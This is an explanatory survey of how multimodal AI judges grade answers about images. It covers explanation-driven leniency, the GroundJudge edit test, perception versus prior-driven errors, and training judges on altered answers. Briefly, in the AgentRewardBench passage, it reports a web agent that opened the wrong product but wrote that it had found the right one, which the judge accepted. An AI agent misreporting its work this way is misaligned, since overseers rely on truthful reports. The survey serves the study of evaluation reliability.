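Making a judge more lenient can lower or raise its agreement with accurate human grades, depending on how many of the answers are correct. The table uses JUPE's average rejection rates without an explanation and with a plain justification.

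| Answers that are correct | Agreement, no explanation | Agreement, plain | Judge marks correct, no explanation | Judge marks correct, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 41% | 61% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 59% | 67% | 79% |
| 80% | 70% | 76% | 73% | 84% |

With these rates, explanations increase agreement when more than about 54% of the answers are correct. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern. Seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement with the answer key from 58% to 33% on the factual questions, where most answers were wrong. On a set of easy maths problems, where 94% of the answers were correct, it raised agreement from 75% to 95%, mainly because the judge accepted almost everything.

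The size of the drop in agreement also depends on the measure. For the average judge on JUPE, a plain justification lowers Cohen's kappa from 0.19 to 0.16, but it lowers Scott's pi by about half, from 0.15 to 0.07. Pi penalises the judge for being more lenient than the answer key. A Pearson correlation between scores might not change if every answer had an explanation and all the scores rose equally. If only some answers had one, their scores would rise relative to the others, which could weaken the correlation.

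Human graders who read the same explanations as the judge may make the same mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from an AI. When the AI added an explanation, people's agreement with its correct answers rose from 67.2% to 78.2%, and their agreement with its wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. These people were answering text questions, not grading images, but if human graders react similarly, a judge could agree with them closely because the explanation misled both. Detecting this requires graders who check the answer against the image before reading the explanation.

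### Scores of models that show their reasoning

The last two columns of the table above follow from a formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers is correct, the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the correct answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of the wrong ones, then the expected share it marks correct is

$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

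At JUPE's average rates, a plain justification adds 11 to 13 points to a model's score, whatever its true accuracy. A model that explains its answers and gets 40% of them right would score 77%, the same as a model that gets every answer right but gives no explanations. This is an extreme case, because the questions were hard and the open judges were easily swayed. With the six closed judges, a model with 50% accuracy would gain an average of about 2 points from a plain justification and 3 from step-by-step reasoning.

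If all the models explain their answers equally well, their scores rise by similar amounts and their ranking should stay mostly the same. The comparison is unfair if only some models show their reasoning or if some write more convincing explanations. Judges can also be more lenient with some models than with others. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts at web tasks, depending on which AI agent made them.

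Some of those failures may have looked like successes because of what the agent wrote. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which supplied the web tasks, describes an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right product, and the judge accepted this claim. None of the AI judges in that benchmark had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge marked as successful had failed. Newer systems can do much better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false positive rates of 1% to 8%, compared with more than 30% for earlier judges.

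Reversing the formula gives a corrected estimate of a model's accuracy:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

To use the correction, researchers must estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample of answers labeled by people. That sample must have the same kind of explanations as the answers being tested. Suppose a model is 50% accurate and explains its answers, but the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$ come from answers without explanations. With JUPE's average rates, the corrected accuracy would be 111%.

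Even with suitable labels, the correction works poorly for a judge this weak. It divides by only 0.17, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. Getting the result to within 5 points would take more than 8,000 labelled answers, half of them right and half wrong. Having people grade the test itself would often be cheaper.

When only the final answer matters, hiding the explanation from the judge is a simpler remedy. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) removes a model's reasoning before grading its short answers, so that a long text can't overwhelm the answer. If the explanation also needs a grade, the judge can assess it separately after deciding whether the answer is correct. This keeps the explanation from influencing that decision. But the judge still has to read the image correctly, and JUPE's judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without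 an explanation.

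## Editing the picture: does the verdict follow?

Swapping a picture for a blank one shows whether a judge needs the picture at all. A more precise test is to change one detail in the picture and see whether the verdict changes too. Khanbayov and Kurban built such a test, called GroundJudge, and ran it on nine multimodal judges. The typical judge changed its verdict after only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. Researchers disagree about whether models miss such details or see them but rely on the text or their own expectations instead.

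### How GroundJudge works

Suppose a bar chart shows that a mine produced 40 tonnes of copper in 2015, and a text about the chart gives this figure correctly. GroundJudge changes the 40 in the text to 60 and adjusts the rest of the reasoning to match, so the mistake can be found only by checking the chart. It then makes two new versions of the chart. In one, the bar is redrawn at 60, so the false claim becomes true. The other is a re-encoding, meaning the same chart saved again without changing what it shows.

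The judge assesses the text that says 60 alongside each chart. Three imaginary judges might respond like this:

| | Original chart (40) | Re-encoded chart (40) | Edited chart (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text true? | No | No | Yes |
| Judge that reads every chart | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Judge that ignores the charts | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Judge that reads the original but misses the edit | Reject | Reject | Reject |

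A judge that ignores the chart and a judge that misses the edit both give the same verdict whether or not the chart is edited, so the edit alone can't distinguish them. GroundJudge therefore adds a check in which the judge uses only the original chart to score the correct text and the text with the planted error. A judge that can read the chart should score the correct text higher, while one that ignores it can only guess.

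The test used 100 charts from ChartQA, 104 images from HallusionBench (a dataset designed to provoke visual mistakes), 16 bar charts from MathVista and 22 maps from ScienceQA. People checked 50 edits from each of the two larger sets and found them all valid. Khanbayov and Kurban tried recolouring objects in everyday photographs too, but left these out because only 70% of the edits worked after seven rounds of fixes. The results may therefore not apply to everyday photographs. They also may not apply to the errors real models make, which are messier than the artificial ones planted in the test.

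### The Verdict Grounding Score and the detection rate

The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is how often a verdict changes when an edit reverses the truth, minus how often it changes after a harmless edit:

$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

On the ChartQA charts, GPT-4o changed its verdict after 35% of the edits that reversed the truth and 8% of the harmless ones, so its VGS was 0.27 (0.35 − 0.08). The subtraction removes changes that have nothing to do with what the chart shows. A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one that changes its verdict after every truth-reversing edit and no harmless ones scores 1. The score doesn't measure whether verdicts are right, so a judge that always gave the wrong verdict would also score 1.

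The detection rate is how often a judge, shown the unedited image, scores the correct text above the one with the planted error. GPT-4o's detection rate on the same charts was 0.58. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image can reach at most 0.5. Its rate will be lower if it often gives both texts the same score, because a tie counts as a failure.

### Estimating how many edits a judge misses

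The gap between the two measures roughly measures how much worse a judge handles edited images than originals. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images on which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, $\pi_2$ the same share for edited images, and $D$ the detection rate.

Khanbayov and Kurban assume that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of the detail matches the text. They also assume that the correct and false texts are equally plausible without the image. Under these assumptions, the judge scores the correct text higher exactly when it has read the original correctly, so $D = \pi_1$.

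A further assumption is that the judge never misreads the original as the planted value. It might take the bar at 40 for a 45, but not for a 60. It therefore rejects the false text at first and changes its verdict only if it reads the edited bar as 60. This means that $\Delta_{\text{flip}} = \pi_2$, and so $\text{VGS} = \pi_2 - \Delta_{\text{null}}$. Subtracting this from the detection rate and rearranging gives the edit-miss rate:

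$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = D - \text{VGS} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

For GPT-4o on charts, this is 0.58 − 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.23. By this estimate, GPT-4o read the detail correctly on 58% of the original charts but only 35% of the edited ones. A "reading" here is the value the judge uses for its verdict, so an edit also counts as missed if the judge detects the new bar but relies on prior knowledge instead.

The edit-miss rate, like the image reliance score, is a net figure, so the actual number of missed edits could be higher than the formula gives.

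Guessing has the opposite effect. The formula counts every success in the detection test as a correct reading. But without the image, the five open judges still scored the correct text higher in up to 51% of cases on ChartQA and 60% on HallusionBench. Suppose GPT-4o read only 44% of the original charts correctly and guessed right on a quarter of the rest. Its detection rate would still be 0.58, but the real gap between original and edited charts would be 9 points instead of 23.

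A judge that relies too much on the text also breaks the assumptions. If it accepts the false 60 from the start, its verdict will likely stay the same when the bar moves to 60. The formula would count this as a missed edit, although the mistake was accepting the text before the edit.

### Results for nine judges

The table gives each judge's average over all four datasets and its average over the two larger ones. The larger datasets should get more weight, but the overall average counts 16 MathVista charts as much as 104 HallusionBench images.

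| Judge | VGS, all four | Detection rate, all four | VGS, two larger | Detection rate, two larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (2026) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| VisualPRM-8B (2025) | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (2025) | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
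| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (2024) | −0.01 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.46 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge, did best on both measures. VisualPRM came second despite its small size, perhaps because its developers trained it specifically to check steps of reasoning about images.

The scores also depended heavily on the kind of picture. GPT-4o had a VGS of 0.95 on the maps and 0.27 on the ChartQA charts. The map edits changed which state was highlighted, and that is probably easier to notice than a change in a bar's height.

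The detection rate was at least as high as the VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 16 MathVista charts, where chance could easily explain it. Khanbayov and Kurban had seen this pattern before they derived the formula, so they wrote down their prediction and then tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a judge they hadn't used. The detection rate was higher than the VGS on all four datasets. On ChartQA, for example, it was 0.21 and the VGS was 0.04.

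The ratio $\pi_2/\pi_1$ estimates how many edits a judge acts on, relative to the details it can read in the originals. The median ratio was 0.54 for the nine judges on the two larger datasets, which is the basis for the finding that judges act on about half of the readable edits.

HallusionBench doesn't fully meet the assumptions behind this figure, because its answers are binary. If the only possible readings are "yes" and "no", a judge that misreads the original must read it as the planted value. MathVista has the same problem. Khanbayov and Kurban examined four open judges more closely on that dataset, and three of them scored texts ending in "yes" at about 7 to 9 out of 10 but equally correct texts ending in "no" at only 3 to 5. ChartQA is the only dataset that is both fairly large and not binary. Its median is about 0.60, so "about half" is a reasonable but imprecise summary.

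### Why Llama noticed every error but never changed its verdict

Each of the 22 maps highlights one US state, and the question asks for its capital. The edit highlights another state instead, which makes the wrong capital in the text correct. Llama-3.2-Vision scored the correct text above the false one for every map (a detection rate of 1.00), but none of its verdicts changed after the edit (a VGS of 0.00).

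This can happen because the detection rate compares scores, while the VGS uses verdicts. GroundJudge gets a verdict by checking whether a score is above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 5, and a judge gives the correct text a 9 and the false text a 7. The judge has detected the error, but both texts pass. If the edit then raises the false text's score to 9, the verdict is still a pass.

Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edits, but individual scores rarely crossed the cutoff. Khanbayov and Kurban don't specify which text these averages describe. A lower score would make sense for the originally correct text, which the edit makes false, but the score for the text with the planted error should have risen.

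The perfect detection rate is very unlikely to be luck. Without the maps, the open judges preferred the correct text at most 64% of the time. Even at that rate, the chance of getting all 22 right is about 1 in 18,000. Llama was clearly using the maps, although its VGS alone would suggest that it ignored them.

Llama did much worse on the other datasets. On the MathVista charts, it gave every text the same score whatever the image, so both of its measures were 0. On the two larger datasets, its detection rates were 0.51 and 0.41, about what guessing would produce. Its overall detection rate of 0.48 therefore averages one perfect result, one zero and two results that show no sign of image use.

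### Are judges nearly blind to images?

GroundJudge suggests that judges do use images. Averaged over all judges and datasets, 41% of verdicts changed after an image edit that reversed the correct verdict, compared with 4% after an edit that left it the same. Judges that ignored images would have changed their verdicts equally often in both cases. By contrast, Zou and colleagues concluded that judges are nearly blind to images, because removing the image barely changed the judges' accuracy.

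The judges also weren't just reacting to marks left by the editing software. For eight of them, Khanbayov and Kurban made the harmless edit by applying the same kind of edit to an irrelevant part of the image, and the VGS changed by only 0.025 on average.

GroundJudge changes one visual detail and keeps the text fluent, which removes most of the textual clues in Zou and colleagues' preference data. GPT-4o can therefore gain little accuracy from the images in that data and still respond to many of GroundJudge's edits. But it missed so many of them that a developer couldn't rely on it to catch a false claim about an image.

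A judge can have a low VGS and still use the image, as the Llama case shows. Khanbayov and Kurban count six combinations of judge and dataset with a VGS below 0.20 but a detection rate above 0.5. They treat these as certain false alarms, in which a developer might wrongly conclude that the judge ignores images. In four of the six, though, the detection rate was between 0.51 and 0.58, too close to 0.5 to rule out guessing with so few images. The clear cases are Llama on the maps and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, where Claude's VGS was 0.19 and its detection rate was 0.71.

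Neither measure has been shown to predict how well a judge chooses among several answers. Khanbayov and Kurban had eight of the judges pick the best of several texts about each ChartQA chart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, picking a text with a visual error only 11% of the time, even though its detection rate on those charts was 0.21. VisualPRM had the highest VGS of the eight but chose wrongly 42% of the time, and Llama chose wrongly 71% of the time.

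Judges with higher detection rates tended to make fewer wrong choices on the maps (Spearman correlation −0.66) but more on the charts (+0.60). Neither correlation was statistically significant, and eight judges are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. The VGS's correlations with wrong choices were −0.42 on the maps and 0.00 on the charts. A developer who needs a judge to select answers should therefore test it on selecting answers.

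### Do models miss the detail or discount it?

GroundJudge can't show whether judges often miss the relevant detail or see it but give more weight to the text or to prior knowledge, because in both cases the verdict doesn't change as it should when the image is edited. Judges need better vision in the first case, but better vision alone won't help much in the second.

If judges missed edits because they were hard to see, they should change their verdicts to match large edits to a bar more often than small ones. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this in one experiment with four open judges and 511 edited charts. Larger edits had no such effect on three of the judges and a tiny effect on the fourth. This is only weak evidence against a purely visual explanation, because even small edits to a bar may be easy to see.

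In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) blame perception for most of the judges' mistakes. They had people label the visual errors in 895 pairs of answers, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture (an existence error) or misreading a sign (a recognition error). The judges were wrong more than 67% of the time on these two types, compared with an average of 41.8% on reasoning tasks. GPT-4o mini, for example, was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs with an existence error.

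But the labels describe what is wrong with an answer, not why the judge accepted it. A judge might see that a room has no lamp and still prefer a fluent answer that mentions one. The mistake would be labeled an existence error, even though the judge saw the room correctly.

The benchmark's filter, which keeps only pairs that small models misjudged, also makes perception look worse, because Li, Wei and colleagues didn't apply it to the reasoning tasks. One of the four small models, Qwen2-VL-7B, was also tested as a judge and had an error rate of 80.9% on recognition. On randomly sampled pairs, the Gemini judges were more than 95% accurate. The comparison therefore can't show that perception is generally harder for judges than reasoning.

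Counting experiments have a similar ambiguity. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five models familiar images with an altered detail, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. The models correctly identified and counted everything in the unaltered images, but on the altered ones their average counting accuracy was only 17%, and about 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. The models may not have detected the third leg, or they may have detected it and still answered from what they had learned about birds.

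In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these possibilities in ten open models. They showed the models pictures of objects in unusual colours and asked what colour the objects were. When a model called a blue banana yellow, the researchers checked whether its activations (the numbers it computes internally) still contained the information that the banana was blue.

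They did this by comparing the activations for the blue banana with those for an ordinary yellow one. The difference was about as large when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20 depending on the model. A simple classifier could also recover the colour from an early stage of processing, with nearly the same confidence in both cases. Right and wrong answers differed mainly at the final stage, where models were more successful if they scored the visible colour well above the expected one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that models detect the colour but prior expectations override it.

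This is good evidence for colour, but the colour of a whole object is much easier to represent than the exact height of a bar. A classifier may also extract information that the model can't use.

Another of their experiments supports the conclusion less directly. When they replaced the activations for the blue banana with those for the yellow one, between 60% and 84% of answers changed from the visible colour to the expected one. This shows that the models need the visual information to answer correctly, but not that they had it when they answered wrongly. When the researchers tried to strengthen the visual signal, accuracy rose by at most 3.8 points.

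*CounterCount* (2026) reports a similar result for counting. The accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. Directing the models' attention to the relevant part of the image moved their answers towards what that part showed, which suggests that at least some of the information was available to them.

A model can also follow its own earlier reasoning instead of the image. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about an image, then replaced it with a very similar one with a different correct answer. The reasoning continued with a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again." Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking normally answered 88.8% of questions correctly, but only 34.1% after the swap. When the user told it to look again in a separate message, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%.

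The model could evidently read the new image, even with all its earlier reasoning still in the prompt. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of attention to the image. The user's instruction raised that attention about twice as much as the model's own reminder did. Doubling the weight on the image also improved a smaller model's accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%.

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, found much less support for the attention explanation. They left the image unchanged and planted a false sentence about it at the start of ten open models' reasoning. On questions about everyday scenes that the models could normally answer, the models recovered from the false sentence 50% of the time with the image and 86% of the time with a written description in its place. For charts, the figures were 69% and 79%.

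Models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the relevant object, and increasing their attention to the image changed the recovery rate by −2.7 to +4.7 points. The larger effect that Shi and colleagues found may be specific to their task, in which they replaced the image after the model had written a long chain of reasoning about it. The gap between images and text suggests that models correct a false claim more easily with written evidence than with an image, even when they can answer the question from either.

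These experiments may not transfer directly to judging, where the false claim comes from someone else's answer. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's message, Kimi-VL's recovery rate on the everyday scenes rose from 17% to 64%, but Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. A model that usually recovers from false claims in its own reasoning can still accept them in text it is given.

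Both explanations are probably partly true. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that a model's answer depends on both how clear the image is and how strongly the model expects a particular answer. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), five models were less accurate when their expectations were very strong, even if they had answered every question about the visual evidence correctly.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about judges in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They asked judges about the disputed detail separately. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread the detail and misjudged the answers in 14.0% of cases, and in another 16.4% it read the detail correctly but still misjudged them. For Flex-Judge, a model trained for judging, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. For these two small judges, weighing the detail was therefore at least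 as common a problem as perceiving it. Some of the mistakes made despite a correct reading may still be visual, because a judge that can read a detail when asked about it might not look for it while comparing answers.

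## Training judges on answers with altered visual details

One question in Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark shows a table of Nobel Prize winners and asks how many more Canada had than Italy in the 1990s. The table lists 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy. A LLaVA model answered 7 and 3, a difference of 4, and its answer received a human score of 1 out of 5. The AI judge Flex-Judge correctly calculated a difference of 7 in its written analysis, but then called the answer accurate and gave it a 5.

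Park and colleagues tried to correct this kind of mistake by training judges on correct answers and copies with altered visual details. The training greatly reduced errors on answers altered in the same way. It also brought the judges' grades slightly closer to human grades, but ordinary training data produced much of the same improvement.

### Misreading the image or following the answer

Park and colleagues measured the problem by pairing correct answers to the benchmark's questions with copies that contained a false visual detail. They counted an error when a judge scored the altered copy at least as high as the correct answer. If the judge could still answer a direct question about the image, they called the error response anchoring, meaning that the judge had followed the answer's wording instead of its own reading of the image. Otherwise, they attributed the error to poor perception.

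| Judge | Correct | Error, image misread | Error, image read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge 7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge 7B after training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Training cut Flex-Judge's anchoring errors by almost half and its perception errors by just over a quarter. We'd expect this pattern if the training mainly taught the judge to use visual details it could already detect.

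The split between the two kinds of error is uncertain, though, because a judge that can't read a detail may still guess it correctly. Suppose every direct question had two possible answers and the untrained Flex-Judge guessed whenever it couldn't see the detail. Half of its perception errors would then look like anchoring, and the true figures would be 18.8% for perception and 4.7% for anchoring. This is an extreme case, since most details are harder to guess, but it is a reason for caution about the claim in Park and colleagues' conference slides that anchoring is the more significant problem.

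The untrained judges chose the correct answer over an altered copy more than 80% of the time when the copy also contained a reasoning mistake. Their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual detail was wrong.

### Making the training data

Park and colleagues started with MMPR, a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers to questions about images. They produced about 3,000 training examples in four steps:

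1. A model such as GPT-5 compares the preferred answer with the answer key. The researchers keep it only if it is correct.
2. The model lists three to six visual details that matter for the answer but don't appear in the question, such as a count or a colour.
3. The model writes two false versions in the same format as the original. One changes only visual details, and the other also adds a reasoning mistake.
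4. The researchers discard any false version whose final answer is still correct.

Here is an invented example for a picture of four cylinders, one of them cyan. The question is how many cylinders are not cyan.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | There are four cylinders and one is cyan, so three are not. |
| Visual detail altered | There are five cylinders and one is cyan, so four are not. |
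| Visual detail and reasoning altered | There are five cylinders and one is cyan, so six are not. |

The second answer is logical, so a judge can tell it is wrong only by checking the picture. Khanbayov and Kurban's detection rate essentially measures how well a judge can tell this answer from the first. The third answer is wrong whatever the picture shows.

Because every false version ends in a wrong final answer, a judge can do well by solving the problem and comparing final answers. The training gives it no practice with visual errors that leave the final answer correct.

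The judge may also learn to recognise the rewriting, because the correct answers are originals from MMPR and the false ones are another model's edits. Li, Wen and colleagues found that reward models can often identify preferred answers from the text alone. Park and colleagues don't report a test without images, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the images.

### The reward and the training algorithm

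During training, the judge reasons in writing about all three answers and then scores them. The correct answer should come first, the one with only a visual error second, and the one with both errors last. If the judge puts $m$ of the three possible pairs in the wrong order, its reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{m}{3}$$

It gets no reward if its output doesn't follow the required format.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the judge grade each set of answers several times, in this case five. It then adjusts the judge to make attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A penalty keeps the judge from drifting too far from its original version.

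The strength of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the five rewards are 1, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the best attempt has an advantage of about 1.6 and the two worst each have an advantage of about −1.1. If all five attempts earn the same reward, no attempt is better than the others, so there is none to reinforce.

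The reward depends only on the final order, so a judge can get much of it without using the picture. A judge that ranks the answers at random scores 0.5 on average. One that ignores the picture but always recognises the bad reasoning will put the third answer last and guess the order of the other two. It will average 0.83, so using the picture can add at most 0.17.

### Agreement with human graders

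Park and colleagues tested the trained judges on the 14 datasets of the 2024 benchmark, in which people graded answers containing models' own mistakes. The score correlations below are unweighted averages across the datasets.

| Judge | Scores: Pearson correlation | Pairs: accuracy, ties left out | Rankings: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge 7B | 0.303 | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| Flex-Judge 7B after training | 0.350 | 64.5% | 0.505 |
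| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.356 | 66.3% | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking after training | 0.381 | 69.1% | 0.444 |
| GPT-4V | 0.424 | 71.7% | 0.361 |
| GPT-4o | 0.439 | 73.6% | – |

The GPT figures come from another team's run of the benchmark, which is why GPT-4V's correlation isn't the 0.490 that Chen and colleagues reported.

Park and colleagues describe their judges as comparable to GPT-4o at scoring. They report an average correlation of 0.404 for Flex-Judge before training and 0.466 after, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. But only GPT-4o's figure is a plain average of its 14 results. When both averages are calculated that way, the trained Flex-Judge is well behind GPT-4o. It did better on only 3 of the 14 datasets.

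They also say their model beats most commercial models at ranking. But GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, the only two commercial models in the comparison, both did better than the trained 4B and 7B judges.

Training improves the judges modestly but consistently. Flex-Judge's score correlation rose on 12 of the 14 datasets and Qwen3-VL's on 11. A 32-billion-parameter version of Flex-Judge also improved, from 0.314 to 0.364, so the benefit isn't limited to very small judges.

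Training raised Flex-Judge's accuracy by 9.1 points on pairs with a planted visual error, but by only 2.2 points on the benchmark's natural pairs. We'd expect some difference, because people also prefer answers for reasons unrelated to visual accuracy. Still, BIRCH, which needs no training, added 2.6 to 9.8 points on pairs from the same benchmark, though some of the labels had been corrected.

The trained judge still missed some natural errors. When asked at what angle a man was holding a plate, one model answered 90 degrees and gave a confused geometrical argument. The human score was 1 out of 5, but the trained Flex-Judge repeated the argument and called the answer accurate.

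It isn't clear which kinds of image the training helps with most. A related paper on grading maths and science answers uses the same training method and reports the largest gains in those subjects. In the main paper, Flex-Judge's score correlation rose by 0.092 on everyday photographs and 0.019 on maths figures, but Qwen3-VL's rose by 0.006 on photographs and 0.048 on maths figures.

### Altered details or ordinary preference data?

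Any additional training on preferred and rejected answers might improve a judge. To check this, Park and colleagues also trained Flex-Judge on ordinary pairs from MMPR. Every version in the next table used 10,000 examples. The pairwise reward is 1 if the judge scores the better of two answers higher, and 0 otherwise.

| Training data | Reward | Scores: Pearson correlation | Pairs: accuracy, ties left out | Rankings: distance |
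|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.303 | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| Ordinary pairs | Pairwise | 0.332 | 64.1% | 0.515 |
| Altered answers | Pairwise | 0.328 | 64.4% | 0.513 |
| Altered answers | Ranking | 0.359 | 64.8% | 0.500 |

With the same reward, training on altered answers was not meaningfully better than training on ordinary pairs. Ordinary pairs alone produced about half of the gain in score correlation and most of the gain in pairwise accuracy. The ranking reward helped more, especially with rankings, but this improvement may come from comparing three answers at once rather than from the altered details. Testing this would require training a judge to rank three ordinary answers of different quality.

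The altered answers may be more useful for catching visual errors specifically, but Park and colleagues don't give the planted-error results for the judge trained on ordinary pairs, so we can't tell.

### M-Judger: learning from errors found by tree search

In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained their judges on mistakes that a model made by itself. They used Monte Carlo tree search to generate solutions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes several continuations from a step in a solution, and the search explores further from the more promising ones. Some of the resulting paths end in the right answer and others don't, and both kinds can be short or long.

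The researchers then paired short and long right paths with short and long wrong ones, in all four combinations, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by preferring longer or shorter answers. They added 13,000 of these pairs to 142,000 ordinary preference pairs. The strongest version, M-Judger-RL, learned first from the ordinary pairs by imitation, then from a mix of both kinds by reinforcement learning.

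To test it, they built M-JudgeBench, which has 3,712 pairs of answers covering ten sub-skills. In the first seven, only one answer in each pair is right. In the last three, both final answers are right, but one has a planted mistake in its reasoning. The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter version, which started from Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would score 50%.

| Sub-skill | Before training | Ordinary pairs only | M-Judger-RL | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
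|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short solutions, same model | 57.7% | 57.1% | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Two short solutions, different models | 80.8% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Two long solutions, same model | 58.8% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 70.0% |
| Two long solutions, different models | 61.9% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 72.5% |
| Right answer without reasoning, wrong solution | 2.7% | 4.3% | 35.6% | 23.3% |
| Short right solution, long wrong one | 65.2% | 90.2% | 73.2% | 61.2% |
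| Long right solution, short wrong one | 52.0% | 26.8% | 51.4% | 74.5% |
| Planted visual error | 90.3% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 99.2% |
| Planted logical error | 95.4% | 97.1% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Planted slip, such as a misspelling | 76.6% | 85.7% | 83.7% | 92.5% |

Overall accuracy rose from 50.8% to 62.4%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64.8%. About two thirds of that gain came from one sub-skill, choosing a bare correct answer over a wrong solution with detailed reasoning. Chen, Yao and colleagues built these pairs from questions that all the models supplying solutions had failed to solve, so a judge can rarely check the answer by solving the problem. M-Judger-RL still scored only 35.6% on these pairs, which is worse than guessing. LLaVA-1.6-7B, a much weaker model that scored near chance on most of the benchmark, got 35.5% on them without any of this training. The gain may therefore come more from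 a weaker preference for detailed reasoning than from a better ability to find the mistake in it.

M-Judger-RL was also no better than guessing when the right solution was long and the wrong one short. Training on ordinary pairs had given it a strong preference for short solutions, and the second stage of training only partly reversed this. Averaging this test with the reverse one, where the right solution was short and the wrong one long, cancels out the preference. The average accuracy rose from 58.6% before training to 62.3% after.

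The tree-search data did little to improve detection of visual errors. M-Judger-RL detected 91.5% of the planted errors, barely more than the model did before training and less than the version trained only on ordinary pairs did.

These errors can also be easier to catch than they look. In one example, a family tree shows how a disease is inherited, and the altered solution calls an affected daughter a son. The final answer, "autosomal recessive", stays the same. But the unchanged text later rules out another kind of inheritance because the same person is female, so a careful judge could find the contradiction without looking at the family tree.

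M-JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys and planted mistakes, not human grades. On VL-RewardBench, the judge's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 80.8%, but ordinary pairs alone had already brought it to 77.2%. It is unclear whether the other 3.6 points came from the tree-search pairs or the reinforcement learning, because no version of the judge received reinforcement learning with ordinary pairs alone. On Multimodal RewardBench, without the safety questions, accuracy stayed at about 65.5%.

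## Grading against a written reference or rubric in place of the picture

Another way to deal with a judge's visual errors is to have it grade against text instead of the picture. People, or a process that people check, write down the necessary visual facts once, and the judge compares each answer with that text. Sun and colleagues' text condition worked this way on a small scale. Unlike a reference the judge writes itself, this text doesn't depend on how well the judge reads the picture. The grades can be very consistent, but errors or omissions in the text can make them wrong.

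### How Humanity's Sixth Sense grades answers

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about what a scene implies but doesn't directly show. One question asks which team probably won a rugby match. The reference answer is the team in white, because several of its players raise their arms after the final whistle while their opponents' shoulders slump.

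Human annotators wrote a reference answer and a rubric for each of the 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos. At least three other people approved each question. Reviewers rejected 85% of the 3,466 questions written, mostly because the answer was plainly visible or because people could reasonably disagree about it.

The judge, Claude Opus 5, receives the question, reference answer, rubric and candidate answer, but by default not the image or video. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion under these rules:

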